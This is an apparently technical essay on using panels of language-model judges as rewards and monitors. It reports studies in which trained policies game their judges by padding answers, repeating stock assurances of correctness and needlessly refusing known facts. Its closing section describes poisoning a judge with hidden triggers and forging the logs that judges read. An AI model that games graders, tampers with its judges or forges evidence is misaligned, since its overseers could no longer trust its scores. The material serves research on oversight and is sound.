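Judges can also make the same error because they follow the same instructions. In the last section, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B looked healthy, but the three held-out judges used the same rubrics as the training judge.

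The researchers also asked the held-out judges to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore score higher by adding claims, including false ones.

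There was no answer key, so the verdicts given without rubrics could be the mistaken ones. That seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because all three judges' verdicts shifted in the same direction and the number of incorrect claims in the answers rose during training. The judges may have applied the rubrics correctly, and if so, a fourth judge using the same rubrics would not have helped.

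### Making the panel the reward

If a policy can exploit one judge, it is tempting to reward it with the verdict of several. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn the scores of k reward models into one reward:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

penalised mean = mean − λD

Here D is the variance of the scores for one answer, as before, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the formulas to four invented answers, with three judges and λ = 0.5.

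| Answer | Scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 7, 7 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Excellent, but one judge misses the point | 9, 9, 5 | 9 | 7.7 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Fools one judge | 8, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The minimum and the penalised mean sharply mark down an answer that fools one judge, but this caution also puts the excellent answer below the merely sound one. All three formulas still rank the last answer first.

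Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and panels of five much smaller ones that differed only in their random seed. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the preferences to imitate human inconsistency. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall when they combined the panel's scores using the minimum or the penalised mean, but the plain mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

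Those results are good, and they are what one would expect if the five models' errors came largely from label noise and chance differences in training. Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. That condition fails when a policy finds answers that every member overrates.

Penalising disagreement steers a policy towards just those answers. Suppose an exploit adds e points to one judge's score for an answer on which k judges otherwise agree. The penalised mean changes by

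e/k − λe²(k − 1)/k²

With three judges, λ = 0.5 and a five-point exploit, the reward falls by 1.1 points. If the same exploit works on all three judges, the reward rises by the full five. The formula can't tell this from a real five-point improvement, because disagreement carries no trace of what the judges share. The penalty doesn't create shared errors. It makes the alternatives unprofitable, so that once real improvements become hard to find, shared errors are the main way left to raise the reward. (Small exploits of a single judge still pay. In this example, anything under three points does.)

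Using the panel in this way also makes it a poor alarm. Training now pushes D down directly, so we can no longer infer much about an answer from a low D.

Zhou tested the strictest version, in which the policy earned a reward only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted its answer. During training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Dissent became rarer and less informative. Before training, at least one judge rejected 59% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones, a ratio of 2.5. After training, the rates were 27% and 21%, a ratio of 1.3.

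The larger Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the reward, accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after. In the run with a single training judge, its acceptance rate rose only to 77%. Rewarding unanimity seems to have made the policy better at fooling a judge outside the panel, as one would expect from the shared-plausibility argument. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhou used 128 test problems for one figure and 1,319 for the other. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as one of the panel's judges, so it isn't very independent of the panel.

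Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, took the averaging approach. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct and using the log of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run rewarded with the true answers. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the model filled its solutions with stock assurances that the answer was right.

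A repeat of the long run used four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators endorsed.

This is stronger evidence against averaging than it may appear, because a single low probability sharply reduces an average of logs. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logs is equivalent to a single evaluator at 31%. The policy still found answers that raised the reward without being right. However, the test is weakened by the fact that only three of the four evaluators were fixed. The first was the policy itself, which changed throughout training.

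Giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the training problems helped this policy more than three additional opinions did. Rentschler and Roberts tested this in another version, with the model again as its own evaluator, by putting the correct answers to a fraction of the problems into the evaluator's prompt. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run with answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. They suggest that these few problems anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may also contribute, since an evaluator that can see the right answer can give "Yes" a probability close to zero, and the log of that probability is a very large penalty.

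### A doubt that five judges share

A panel can also pass on an error that no policy searched for. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0, and "I don't know" always scored 0.5.

Training with a lenient judge teaches a model to guess, so the researchers made each judge stricter by raising the confidence it needed to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted about 35% of the untrained model's answers and rejected many that it rated as very probably right.

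The judges were especially likely to doubt answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions included 12 about such capitals that the untrained Llama model answered correctly, and a Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. When tested after training on questions it had not seen, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had been refusing.

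An experiment to test the cause used a milder grader built from fixed verdicts and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. The Llama model refused 5% of the former capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

A vote among judges did not correct the doubt. Judges from four developers mostly rejected the same right answers. When one of them rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance then formed a jury of five, which accepted an answer if at least three members did, and made it equally strict. Overall, the jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it rejected 11 of the 12 former capitals for the Qwen student and 10 for the Llama student. The Qwen student went on to refuse 85% of the former capitals it knew, and the Llama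 student refused 95%.

The judges agree here, but a disagreement alarm would be of little use anyway, because once the model says "I don't know", the panel has no answer to grade.

The strict setting caused much of the damage. A looser jury would have rejected only two of the 12 answers for one student and four for the other, though the researchers did not train a model with that jury. Neither student lost any of the capitals when the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more knowledgeable model.

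The same study helps explain why errors shared by judges are more serious. When a judge rewarded particular wrong answers, the effect was mostly limited to the training questions. A model's own judge favored its wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones. The errors that spread to new questions followed a pattern the model could recognize from the question or from the form of its answer, such as the judges' shared doubt about former capitals.

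### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy changes how a judge reaches its verdict, without changing the number of judges. The judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained in view throughout, and could accept only if the two matched. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the answer it wrote down was correct 97% of the time. When the judge was only told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the matching rule gave a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

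The reason is simple. A judge that truly answers for itself can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems without help, which puts the ceiling at 7%. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that, so the displayed answer must have been influencing the judge's own solution under the first instruction.

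Zhou also based the reward on a judge's independent solution, this time hiding the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at math hardly changed.

Having a judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. In a test on programming problems, a judge chose the best of 16 candidate programs. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate for the programs it chose was 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which they passed real tests. Committing to a solution first cut this gap to 23 points. For the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 59 points to 64 because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

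The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which essays and medical advice don't have. And it relies on the judge and the policy making different mistakes. In the Colombian law test, most models that missed a question chose the same wrong option, and a judge that shared the policy's mistake would accept it whether or not the judge committed to an answer first.

### Where exploitation did not appear

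Much of this evidence comes from small models and short answers. No judge in Zhou's experiments had more than 14 billion parameters, and grade-school math is now easy for leading models. Liu et al. and Mahmoud et al. used stronger judges on open-ended tasks, but without an answer key. None of these studies trained a policy against a frontier judge and then used known answers to check whether frontier judges from other developers accepted the same errors.

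Zhou also deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low, which left room for a large gap between the judge's pass rate and that accuracy. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap at 20% accuracy can be at most 80 points, and training produced one of 74. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. No gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the policy started at 89% accuracy.

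The policy's high accuracy doesn't make the judge any better, however. In the run with long reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, though there were fewer of them. A capable policy working on problems at the edge of its ability would be back in the accuracy range where Zhou found large gaps.

Exploitation also depended partly on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs. In those three, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the outputs grew longer. The other two runs showed neither change. Zhou had Qwen3-4B grade the answers from three of the five runs. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two runs with exploitation, and was 31% in the one without.

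## Which differences between judges reduce shared errors

A panel can catch only the errors that its judges don't share, so its value depends on how the judges differ. The differences range from the wording of a prompt to the way a judge checks an answer. No single experiment compares them all, but several studies together suggest a rough ranking, from differences that hardly matter to those that matter most.

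### Why separate construction is not enough

Engineers compared independently built programs long before anyone compared learned judges. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority's output. Some systems treated a disagreement as an alarm. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed.

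These designs assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

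Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures had been independent (about 126 times, worked back from the published test statistic). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer handled only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

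Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent construction doesn't give independent failure. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write that fail on a given input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ², and over all inputs

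chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Two programs that failed independently would both fail with probability p². The two figures match only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to judges. Suppose that 80% of bad answers each fool 5% of the judges a developer might choose, and the other 20% each fool 60% of them. A typical judge then accepts 16% of bad answers. Two judges chosen at random both accept 7.4%, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. Five judges all accept 1.6%, compared with 0.01%. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0.36, even without any copying. Zhou's shared-plausibility argument has the same form, with plausibility in place of difficulty.

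In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. In the formula, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. If the answers that are hard for one kind of judge are no harder than average for the other, the covariance is zero and the two fail together only by chance. A difference between judges therefore reduces shared errors to the extent that it changes which answers are hard.

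Programs written by AI coding agents share errors, as human-written programs do. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed on the same test 429 times in a million, compared with an expected 115, and the shared failures occurred across languages and agent systems. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had not attributed the errors in their own study to the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

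Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed.

### Repeated samples and new prompts

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) that a second call to a different model was a better use of money than another call to the same model in almost every case. Apollo planted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions in records of coding agents' work, then had 16 models rate the severity of the failures in 2,904 records from 1 to 10. For most models, averaging several scores from the same model barely brought the ratings closer to the reference labels. Averaging cancels a judge's random variation but not its bias, and the strongest models vary little to begin with.

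A new prompt changes a judge's verdicts more than a new sample does, but still not much. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) tested seven models from seven developers, each with three substantially different prompts, as 21 judges of product information for online shops. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as "color: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The judges graded 12,726 products.

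The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Since each family had only one model, the 0.53 is the correlation between one model's errors under different prompts. The overall average was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of the majority vote |
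|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

Using three prompts instead of one added about two points, both for a single model and for a panel of seven. Adding two models to the single model, which also makes three judges, helped more. The size of these gains is uncertain because the full panel helped make the answer key. When most of the panel agreed with the label from the program that generated the product, the researchers accepted that label without review. This happened for 89% of the products and favors the largest panel. It also hides any errors the panel shared with the program, so the true correlations may be higher.

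In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in code. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompting strategies. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independence would have allowed. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompting strategy.

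### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting weights. Two models can differ only in their seeds, so comparing them is a good way to measure how much diversity comes from chance alone. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their pretraining seed, which also determined the sample of text that each one read. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task.

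The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source. On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest ones matched people's choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Differences appeared once the models chose among many answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used the others to score its choice. These are the results for the largest models.

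| Who scores the summary | Average summary | Winner of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that picked the winner | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models with a different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first model's score and the others' is 0.25 when the models differ only in fine-tuning seed and 0.53 when they also differ in pretraining seed. A developer whose held-out judge differed only in its fine-tuning seed would therefore see less than half the disagreement they would see with a separately pretrained judge.

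The reward models also agreed less about how to rank the policy's outputs as it trained on Reddit summaries with reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed least. A disagreement alarm depends on this pattern, in which judges agree on ordinary outputs and disagree when the policy starts producing unfamiliar ones.

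Eisenstein and colleagues then built panels of five, averaged their scores, and used a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator. When panels with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the evaluator scored their choice higher than the original policy's summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for panels with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. On the assistant task, with 32 answers to choose from, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. Both kinds of panel therefore beat a single model there, but different pretraining seeds added only about a point over different fine-tuning seeds.

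The difference was clearer in some of the training runs. With 770-million-parameter reward models on the Reddit task, the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model, from 0.03 to 0.01. The evaluator's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained with a fine-tuning panel, which is a sign of overoptimisation. The score rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for policies trained with a pretraining panel.

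Even the pretraining panels missed some errors entirely, because their members gave high scores to outputs that contained them. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about 50% in policies trained with the panel and in policies trained with three of its five members separately. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Training for accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong.

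Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within such panels is a good indicator of uncertainty in cases close to the line between good and bad answers, but not for answers far from anything in the models' training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work has mostly refined these findings. To make panels cheaper, some developers attach several small scoring layers to one shared model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), panels in one comparison resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model. This fits the seed results because members with separate adapters share less of their processing, though they still share a pretrained model.

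*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, and gives the rate of reduction. The proof treats the models as independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. Averaging does not remove an error that every run shares, such as overrating lists. Afrin and Shihab similarly conclude from this literature that different seeds or model names do not guarantee different errors once optimisation begins.

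### Size and architecture

Eisenstein and colleagues still found a gap between pretraining seeds when they used larger reward models, but they did not test panels of mixed sizes. The best evidence on size and architecture comes from a much larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They studied existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

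When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choices would agree 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to this rate.

| | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, for models of average accuracy from different companies | 40% | 60% |
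| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds up three of the published coefficients, and the Hugging Face starting rate also assumes different architectures. Models of similar size also shared more errors. A different architecture helps, but two models that differ in both company and architecture still share many more errors than chance would produce. These features account for only a third of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face, so much of what makes two models alike must come from other factors.

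### Training and preference data

Some of the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared can be traced to the data. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and every reward model trained on their comparisons could learn those preferences, which the policies then greatly exaggerated. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. New preference data might not have removed that error.

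In the same experiment, the larger T5 model used as an outside check had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the data. This comparison showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. PaLM 2 also differed from T5 in size and training, so the shared data may not explain the whole difference in results.

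In an early experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and saw their scores diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so the divergence may have understated the exploitation.

Training data can also link judges from different companies. For example, Liu and colleagues' Qwen judge was trained on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A developer choosing a held-out judge therefore needs to know what it was trained on as well as who built it.

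### Developers

Choosing judges from different developers usually changes the architecture, data and training methods at once. This is the most useful difference available with off-the-shelf models. In Apollo's tests, all the best panels of two or three judges included models from more than one company. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These small gains are probably somewhat overstated because Apollo selected and scored the panels on the same data.

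Apollo also subtracted each model's score from the reference severity and correlated the differences across models. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern, so models from the same developer don't always make similar errors.

One of Apollo's examples shows bias within a model family. A coding agent saved a website token to a file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference severity was 2. Three Claude models gave 2 or 3, and two Gemini models gave 1, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave 5, 7 and 8. A panel of only GPT models would have agreed that this harmless act was fairly serious, while a mixed panel would have disagreed.

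The reference severities came from other language models, which could distort all these figures. Apollo adjusted its pipeline until the labels matched its staff's judgment in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. Random noise in the labels would tend to raise the correlation for every pair of judges, so it probably doesn't explain why the Claude and GPT families stand out but the Gemini family doesn't.

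Models from different companies can also be nearly identical. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, or all but about four of some 3,100. For two Llama models from Meta, one of which builds on a close relative of the other, the figure was only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Different vendor names are therefore weak evidence that two judges are independent. Comparing two judges' wrong answers on a few hundred questions would reveal a pair like this without information from either vendor.

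Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. A held-out judge should therefore come from a different family than the policy, as well as the training judge.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose using models' ordinary writing to measure how different two models are from each other. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran the texts through a compression program. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, the models share patterns. They adjusted for the mix of characters in the texts by repeating the measurement on scrambled copies.

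The adjusted distance predicted which pairs of models would fail together on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance would produce, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This excess fell from 0.167 for the closest group of pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. When pairs were grouped by differences in the meaning of their responses, the excess barely changed, from 0.141 for the closest pairs to 0.139 for the most distant.

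The method is a weak guide to choosing a particular pair of judges. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Without the adjustment, the correlation was slightly positive. Nobody has yet used the measure to choose a panel and then tested the panel. Even the most distant pairs shared more failures than chance would produce, which suggests a limit to how much a developer can reduce shared errors by choosing among ordinary language models.

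### Method of checking

Judges that use the same method can struggle with the same answers, even when different developers built them. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests varying the method rather than the developer. The clearest evidence among learned judges is Zhou's finding that a judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. Making that change within a single model reduced false positives much more than switching to any other model in the study. Running tests and inspecting files directly differ even more from reading an answer and forming an opinion.

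A very simple check can be enough if it measures the right thing. Eisenstein and colleagues identified the drift towards lists by hand, then measured it with a short text-matching rule. The rule did not assess quality, but it tracked a change that a panel of reward models had encouraged. The weakness of this approach is that someone first had to notice the lists.

No study described here measured the error correlation between judges that use different methods, so ranking method first rests on theory and these large individual effects. A new method also doesn't help if the instructions are wrong. Ron and colleagues' agents had trouble with the same passages of one specification, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges all followed one lopsided rubric.

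N-version researchers tried to reduce shared errors by using more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe one project that wrote two specifications independently and compared them before any programming began. In another, one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, and Knight and Leveson considered these independent only in syntax. By the same reasoning, rewording a rubric for a second judge should do little to reduce shared errors, and having someone else write a rubric from scratch should help more.

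### How much difference is enough

The formula for the effective number of judges gives a limit for each of these correlations. The table's last column shows how often a second judge repeats the first one's mistake if each is wrong on 10% of answers. For independent judges, this would be 10%.

| Average error correlation | Example | 3 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges | Second judge repeats a mistake |
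|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | One model with different prompts | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 58% |
| 0.34 | Models from different developers | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 41% |
| 0.1 | Hypothetical | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 | 19% |

The first two correlations come from Scarinci and colleagues' product data, and other tasks will give other values. Two judges with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, slightly better than ten judges with a correlation of 0.53. For judges from different developers, most of the benefit comes from the first three or four. A developer who wants further improvement would gain more by adding a less similar judge than by adding an eleventh similar one.

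How low the correlation needs to be depends on how many mistakes the developer is willing to miss. If both judges are wrong 10% of the time, a single held-out judge will catch four out of five of the training judge's mistakes only if their correlation is no higher than about 0.11. All 36 pairs in Kohli's panel had higher correlations, the lowest being 0.16. Catching that many mistakes probably requires a different method of checking, or several held-out judges.

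These figures describe ordinary answers, but optimisation can make a judge from another developer much less useful, as Zhou found with Gemma, and as Rentschler and Roberts found with their four evaluators. A low correlation before training is a reason to put a judge on the panel, but the developer training the policy needs to measure the correlation again on the policy's later outputs.

### Accuracy and diversity

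Choosing an inaccurate judge is the easiest way to get disagreement with the others. Suppose a training judge has accepted 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and a developer is choosing between two held-out judges. The first is accurate but resembles the training judge, and it rejects 40% of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones. The second is unrelated to the training judge but inaccurate, and it rejects 70% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones.

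| Held-out judge | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Weak but unrelated | 35 | 285 | 11% |

The weak judge catches more bad answers, but someone has to review 320 flags to find them. A reviewer with time for only 39 would find about 20 bad answers using the first judge and about four using the second. The weak judge makes sense only if review takes little effort or a missed exploit would do serious harm.

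Choosing the most accurate judges has a drawback, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. On Helm, high accuracy in both models raised their agreement on wrong answers six times as much as sharing a developer did. Apollo found the same tendency among severity ratings. Its two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference. Part of this may come from faulty answer keys, since the better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are errors in the key. Eckhardt and Lee's model also predicts some of it, because once judges stop making mistakes on easy answers, their remaining mistakes are concentrated on answers that are hard for all of them.

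A held-out judge needs to be right where the training judge is wrong, so average accuracy is also the wrong criterion for choosing one. xVerify, the smallest judge in Lyu and colleagues' study, was also the hardest to fool. Scarinci and colleagues, whose judges ranged from 76% to 93% accurate, ask whether a panel should have a minimum standard. A sensible standard would be how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones among those the training judge has accepted.

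Repairing judges can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs involved more than one program, and one of their explanations is that testing had already removed the mistakes more particular to single programs. They had given each program its own set of entry tests because a common set could filter out the same faults from every program. Developers who tune every judge on one benchmark lose that protection, because any flaw the benchmark misses can remain in all of them.

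## Tampering with a judge, its training data or its evidence

The shared errors described so far were unintentional, but an attacker, or a policy with access to the system that grades it, can also create errors deliberately. The attacker might change a single judge's weights, its instructions or the code that turns its output into a score. The attacker might also corrupt something that several judges share, such as a base model or a preference dataset, or change the evidence the judges read, such as logs, test results and files.

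### Three judges and one bad answer

Suppose judges A, B and C would each correctly score a bad answer 3 out of 10. The developer accepts any answer that at least two judges score 6 or higher, and an attacker wants the bad answer to pass.

| What the attacker changes | A | B | C | D | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Reject |
| Judge A's weights | 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Reject |
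| A dataset behind A and B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 8 | Accept |
| A dataset behind all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Accept |
| The test log that all three read | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Accept |

Disagreement is 8 whether the attacker has compromised one of the three judges or two. A developer who assumes that the judge with the outlying score is faulty would remove the compromised judge in the first case, but the only sound judge in the second.

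Engineers say that a majority vote *masks* a single fault, because the system's output stays right even though one part has failed. If the system records only the final verdict, the developer never learns that judge A has failed. If a second judge then fails in the same way, the two will outvote the last sound one.

How much protection a majority vote gives depends on what the judges share. If each of three judges independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in the attacker's favor, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%. If two of them share a base model that has a 5% chance of carrying a flaw that compromises both, the majority fails 5% of the time, as often as a single judge.

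The forged log in the last row is different, because all three judges score the log accurately. Their scores would be the same if the answer really deserved a 9, so the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved for shared errors applies here too.

### Compromised judges that look normal

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge's benchmark results can't guarantee its integrity. It describes *BadJudge*, by Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), as the first formal study of judges with hidden triggers. In that study, the researchers altered part of the training data of a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, so that it would favor answers containing a hidden trigger.

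In the most severe version, the judge's average score for the attacker's answers rose from 1.51 to 4.90. GPT-4o-mini, which was not attacked, gave them an average of 1.61. The compromised judge still looked normal on ordinary answers, matching GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 36 of 80, compared with 34 of 80 before the attack.

A routine comparison of the two judges on ordinary answers would therefore not have revealed the attack, but a comparison on the attacker's answers would have shown a gap of more than three points. An alarm would have had to depend on the size of the gap, because the judges scored more than half of the ordinary answers differently even before the attack.

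Some other versions of the attack would be harder to spot. When the attacker used the judge to mark down a rival's answers, its average score for them fell only from 1.44 to 1.04, because the scores were already low. GPT-4o-mini gave those answers an average of 1.90, so the gap between the two judges grew by only 0.4 points. In a few versions, agreement on ordinary answers dropped sharply, once to 16 of 80, which a developer with a record of earlier agreement might notice.

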